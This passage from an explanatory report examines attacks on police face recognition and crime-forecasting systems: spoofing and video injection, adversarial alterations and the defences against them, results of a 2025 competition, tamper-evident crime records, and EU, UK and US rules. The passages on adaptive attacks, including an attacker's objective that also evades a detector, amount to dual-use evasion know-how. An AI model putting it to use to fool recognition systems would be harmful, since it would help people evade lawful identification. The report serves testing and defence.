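The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test these checks but sets no pass mark. Laboratories report the share of genuine people that a check rejects and, for each type of attack, the share of attempts it accepts. Reporting each type separately reveals, for example, a weakness against masks in a check that performs well against photographs.

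*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, September 2023), NIST's main test of passive checks, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on stored pictures and videos. Several developers' algorithms were good at detecting printed photographs, screen replays, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks. Some other types of attack caused high error rates in every algorithm.

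The best product missed almost no prints or replays, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms in that test rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users.

All the attacks were publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them. A new kind of mask might fool the software more often. On the other hand, NIST did not test active checks, depth sensors or infrared cameras, which may catch attacks that passive software misses.

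### Why street cameras are different

Developers design most spoof checks for someone who stands close to the lens, faces it and wants the system to accept them. If the result is unclear, the system can prompt the person to try again. A camera on a police van films passers-by, who can't be asked to turn their heads and whose faces are smaller, moving and often partly hidden.

A passport gate stops an impostor by staying shut when it rejects a suspicious face, but a street camera that ignores one lets an evader walk on. The camera's check would have to raise an alert instead, which could flag the many people who cover their faces because of cold weather, illness or religion. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of the faces that British live systems scanned in 2024 would have produced 46,000 alerts.

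Ngan and colleagues tested whether algorithms could detect evasion as well as impersonation. However, they had in mind an unattended camera, such as one at a casino entrance, rather than one on a crowded pavement.

### Checking that the video comes from a camera

A spoof check may accept injected video that shows a convincing living face. Injection attack detection therefore examines how the video reached the system. A phone app can look for a virtual camera (software that imitates a real camera), an emulator (software that mimics a phone) or signs of tampering with the operating system.

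A camera can also sign its video. It calculates a short code, called a digest, from each stretch of video and signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Changing a single frame changes the digest, so the signature no longer matches. This would expose a face swap made after the video left the camera, as may have happened at Waterloo. It would not expose a mask held up to a genuine camera, or fake video signed by an attacker who had obtained the key.

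The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, covers testing for injection attacks. It separates how the attacker inserts the video from what the video shows, such as a deepfake. Burt (2026) reports in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia Public Security blocked every attack in a laboratory test in October. The result made Idemia one of the few face recognition suppliers with confirmed compliance with a standard for injection attacks.

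FaceTec, which sells liveness checks, has announced a similar result. According to Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD IAD tests by BixeLab Ingenium*, none of 48 injection attacks on phones and websites succeeded. A laboratory can use only the methods it knows, so these attacks were not a random sample of what criminals try. Even if they had been, the true success rate could still be about 6%. A test on phones and websites is also a poor guide to the security of the network between a CCTV camera and a police server.

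### Training on attacks and cleaning the picture

Adversarial training includes altered pictures in the matcher's training data. In its standard form, developers

choose θ to minimise the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training picture, δ an alteration, ε the largest size allowed for it and J the measure of error. For each picture, the inner step finds the most harmful alteration, and the outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. Finding the alterations makes training slower.

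The network learns to resist alterations no larger than ε, but patterned glasses change a few pixels by much more. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to types of attack not included in their training.

Input purification leaves the matcher unchanged and cleans the picture first, for example by blurring it or having another network reconstruct the face. Cleaning can remove detail that the matcher needs to recognise a genuine user, so some systems purify only the pictures that a detector flags. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that this avoids rejecting too many genuine users. However, an altered picture that the detector misses reaches the matcher uncleaned.

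### The 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics that compared such defences. The organisers gave teams clean pictures from two public datasets and copies altered by ten attack methods. They kept back a test set of good-quality pictures, similar to visa photographs, with 44,000 evasion attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. Three of the four attack methods in the test set were new to the teams.

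All the attacks were digital. The organisers calculated the more sophisticated ones on a separate network, so they were black-box attacks on the teams' software.

In one track, the software had to tell altered pictures from clean ones.

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry (winner) | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| Team-Roma | 8.7% | 0.4% |
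| Polish Samurai | 0.5% | 15.2% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

BioLab trained a small network to recognise each of the ten attack methods and then added up its scores for all ten. This worked well even on new methods. SaeidUCC's entry labelled every picture clean, so it ranked first for avoiding false alarms but detected no attacks. Team-Roma's misses came largely from one attack method, which draws a grid of black lines over the face.

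The winner's 3.5% false alarm rate would still burden the police. At that rate, the retrospective searches British police ran in 2024 would have produced about 8,800 false alarms, and CCTV stills are lower in quality than visa photographs.

In the other track, matchers had to keep working under attack. The organisers scored them by

robustness = (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR)

The table shows the best entry from each of the three teams. EER, the equal error rate, is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, and ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of attacks that succeed. A perfect matcher would score 1. The winner, Team-Roma, scored 0.51, with an EER of 26% under attack and an ASR of 31%. SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are calculated attacks of the kind described earlier, and PI-FGSM concentrates its changes in small patches.

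| Test | Team-Roma: blurring | Gradient Ascent: reconstruction | SaeidUCC: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate on clean pictures | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Evasion by black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Evasion by corrupting pixel values | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Evasion by PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Evasion by SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation by PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
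| Impersonation by SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

Blurring and reconstructing images reduced the effect of faint, calculated changes but did little against crude damage. An operator would see that damage, so it matters most where nobody looks at the images.

Accuracy on clean pictures was poor. SaeidUCC's matcher got 39% wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. But Tremoço and colleagues give no results for the same networks without their defences, so it is unclear how much each defence reduced accuracy. SaeidUCC's network may have been weak even without adversarial training, so its result is poor evidence against adversarial training in general. Blurring can't explain all of Team-Roma's lead, because the team's matcher had also learned from a large outside collection of faces, although the rules limited training to the supplied data.

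Even the winner's 4.1% is far from what police require. At that setting, about one in 24 comparisons between strangers gives a false match, compared with roughly one in 60 million for the British live system.

### When the attacker knows the defence

The organisers calculated these attacks without taking the teams' defences into account. A determined attacker would include the defence in the calculation. If D is the cleaning step and g the detector's suspicion score, an evader can

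choose x′ to minimise s(f(D(x′)), f(r)) + c · g(x′)

where c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The other symbols have the same meaning as before.

In the earlier example of a picture with 10,000 pixels and no defence, changing every pixel by just over 0.4% of the brightness range lowers the score from 0.8 to below the threshold of 0.6. Suppose the system averages each block of four pixels, and positive and negative weights are scattered at random. Averaging partly cancels the old pattern, so an attacker who still uses it needs changes of more than 1.6%. An attacker who knows about the averaging gives all four pixels in a block the same change, chosen to suit their combined weight, and needs only about 1.1%. A tester who used only the old pattern would conclude that the defence forces attackers to make changes four times as large, but the true figure is about 2.7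 times.

Tremoço and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences for image recognition. The three researchers designed attacks for each defence, and broke six completely and one partly. Police buyers should therefore give testers time to design an attack against the defence and full details of how it works, since those details may not stay secret.

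### Several matchers instead of one

Using several different models may make a system harder to fool, but the benefit depends on how the police combine the results. Suppose an evasion pattern works against each of three models 40% of the time, independently. If a match from any one model counts, the attacker has to fool all three and succeeds 6% of the time. If all three must agree, the attacker only has to fool one and succeeds 78% of the time. Accepting any single match also makes impersonation easier, as lowering the match threshold does, while requiring all three to agree makes it harder, as raising the threshold does.

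Models trained on similar data often fail together, which reduces the benefit of combining them. Combining models with very different designs should help more, since the transformers in the face-paint experiment recognised most of the faces that fooled FaceNet. Combining several algorithms also improved the results in NIST's spoof test, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*.

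### Protecting crime records

A false crime report can look exactly like a true one, so safeguards for crime forecasting depend on knowing where each record came from and whether other evidence supports it.

A police force can keep a log of who entered each record, whether it came from a caller or an officer, and every later change. To make tampering visible, the system can chain the entries together:

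hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

H is a function that turns data into a short digest, and hᵢ is the digest stored with entry i. Editing an old entry changes every digest after it, so another organisation that keeps a copy of the latest digest would be able to detect the edit. The log would show that a supervisor had downgraded an assault after the report was filed, but not that an officer had written a false report or talked a victim out of complaining. If such an officer is caught later, the force can remove all of that officer's records and run the forecast again.

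Automatic checks for unusual numbers are of limited use because they can miss small additions. In the earlier example of 1,000 grid cells that average two burglaries a month each, an alarm set at eight burglaries in any cell would produce only about one false alarm a month, but it would miss three added reports in a cell about 95% of the time. It makes more sense to look for unusual patterns by officer or telephone number, or for records with no counterpart elsewhere, such as Connecticut's false traffic tickets.

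Victim surveys can reveal crimes that never reached the police, as in Bogotá, but they are too imprecise to detect a small attack. If a survey of 1,000 people in a district of 50,000 finds that 5% were victims, the estimate is 2,500 victims, give or take about 700, so five false records would go unnoticed. Surveys are better at showing that a district's records have been incomplete for years.

Withdrawing the software is the simplest safeguard. Santa Cruz in California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in 2020. Withdrawal stops the software from contributing to the feedback loop, but commanders may still use the same bad records to plan patrols. A police department loses little by giving up forecasts as unhelpful as those in Plainfield. The case for withdrawal is weaker where a trial has found less crime and the forecasts use victims' reports, as in Philadelphia.

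### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act bans some uses and puts duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists individual crime prediction among the practices banned since February 2025, but the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban would probably cover a score like Chicago's but not a forecast of crime on a particular street.

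Real-time face recognition by police in public places is also banned, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Other remote biometric identification is classed as high-risk.

For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models and adversarial examples, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". It also requires suppliers to reduce harmful feedback loops in systems that go on learning after their release. These are the closest legal duties to the attacks described here, but they have three gaps:

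- The cybersecurity duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", which may not include an officer with a valid password.
- The 2024 list of high-risk police systems covers assessments of people and evidence but does not mention forecasts of places.
- Article 15 sets no test and no pass mark.

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, and suppliers who follow these are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Partly because of these delays, the EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties for police and biometric systems to 2 December 2027. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

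### The British plan

British law already gives police a strong reason to test for bias. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken their equality duty because they had never checked whether their live facial recognition system was biased by race or sex. The court found it understandable that the supplier had kept the details needed for a test confidential, but held that this did not excuse the police.

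In the plan that the government published on 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced that police technologies must undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender or race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology if it broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) would extend the framework to other public bodies.

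The announcement does not mention tests against disguises, injected video or altered models. The new rules might still cover them, because the consultation response calls for systems to be "properly evaluated", based on sound science and kept under review (EconoTimes, *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details*, 2026). William Webster, who holds the existing oversight post, supports the plan but asks how national technical standards will emerge and who will judge whether each technology works (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). The answers will largely determine whether anyone tests for attacks.

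The bill has not yet come before Parliament. MPs opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) mentions concerns about bias in face recognition, but not about security.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on police use of face recognition or crime forecasting. A White House memorandum of April 2025 told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to plan for its risks, but it does not bind local police. Some states have stricter rules:

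- Virginia requires software used by local police to find at least 98% of the right people in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups.
- Washington State requires suppliers to let outsiders test for accuracy and unfair differences between groups. Agencies must also test a system under working conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects.

| Rules | Accuracy or bias | Deliberate attack | Start |
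|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy duty; checks for biased data | Protection required, no set test | December 2027 |
| British plan | Independent bias tests | Not mentioned in the announcement | Awaits legislation |
| Virginia | NIST score and small group differences | No test specified | 2022 |
| Washington State | Independent and working tests | No test specified | 2021 |

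A system could meet Virginia's accuracy standard without being tested against attempts to fool it, because NIST measures accuracy on people who are not trying to deceive the software and tests spoofs and morphs separately.

### Objections to publishing the results

Police and suppliers argue that publishing weaknesses would help criminals. New York police officials used this argument to oppose a city law requiring them to disclose their surveillance tools. Washington State's law partly reflects this concern by not requiring suppliers to give testers access in a way that would increase the risk of cyberattacks or reveal proprietary data. The AI Act puts police entries in its register of high-risk systems in a non-public section. Suppliers also worry that test results for an old version will damage the reputation of a newer one, as Cognitec's reply to the British test shows.

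The security argument for secrecy is strongest for details that someone could copy, such as a working pattern or the exact threshold of a live camera. It is much weaker for the share of attacks that succeeded, because buyers need that figure and it is of little use to attackers. *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection PAD*, a guide by the face recognition company Paravision, explains that NIST tested nine types of attack but briefly described only those that several suppliers detected well. This is a workable compromise because buyers can see that products failed against the other types without learning how to carry them out.

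The US Department of Homeland Security also tests spoof and deepfake detection. It plans to name suppliers in the results of its next round, according to *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026). Dated results for a named version would also address much of the suppliers' complaint, because suppliers could submit the newer version and publish its score beside the old one.
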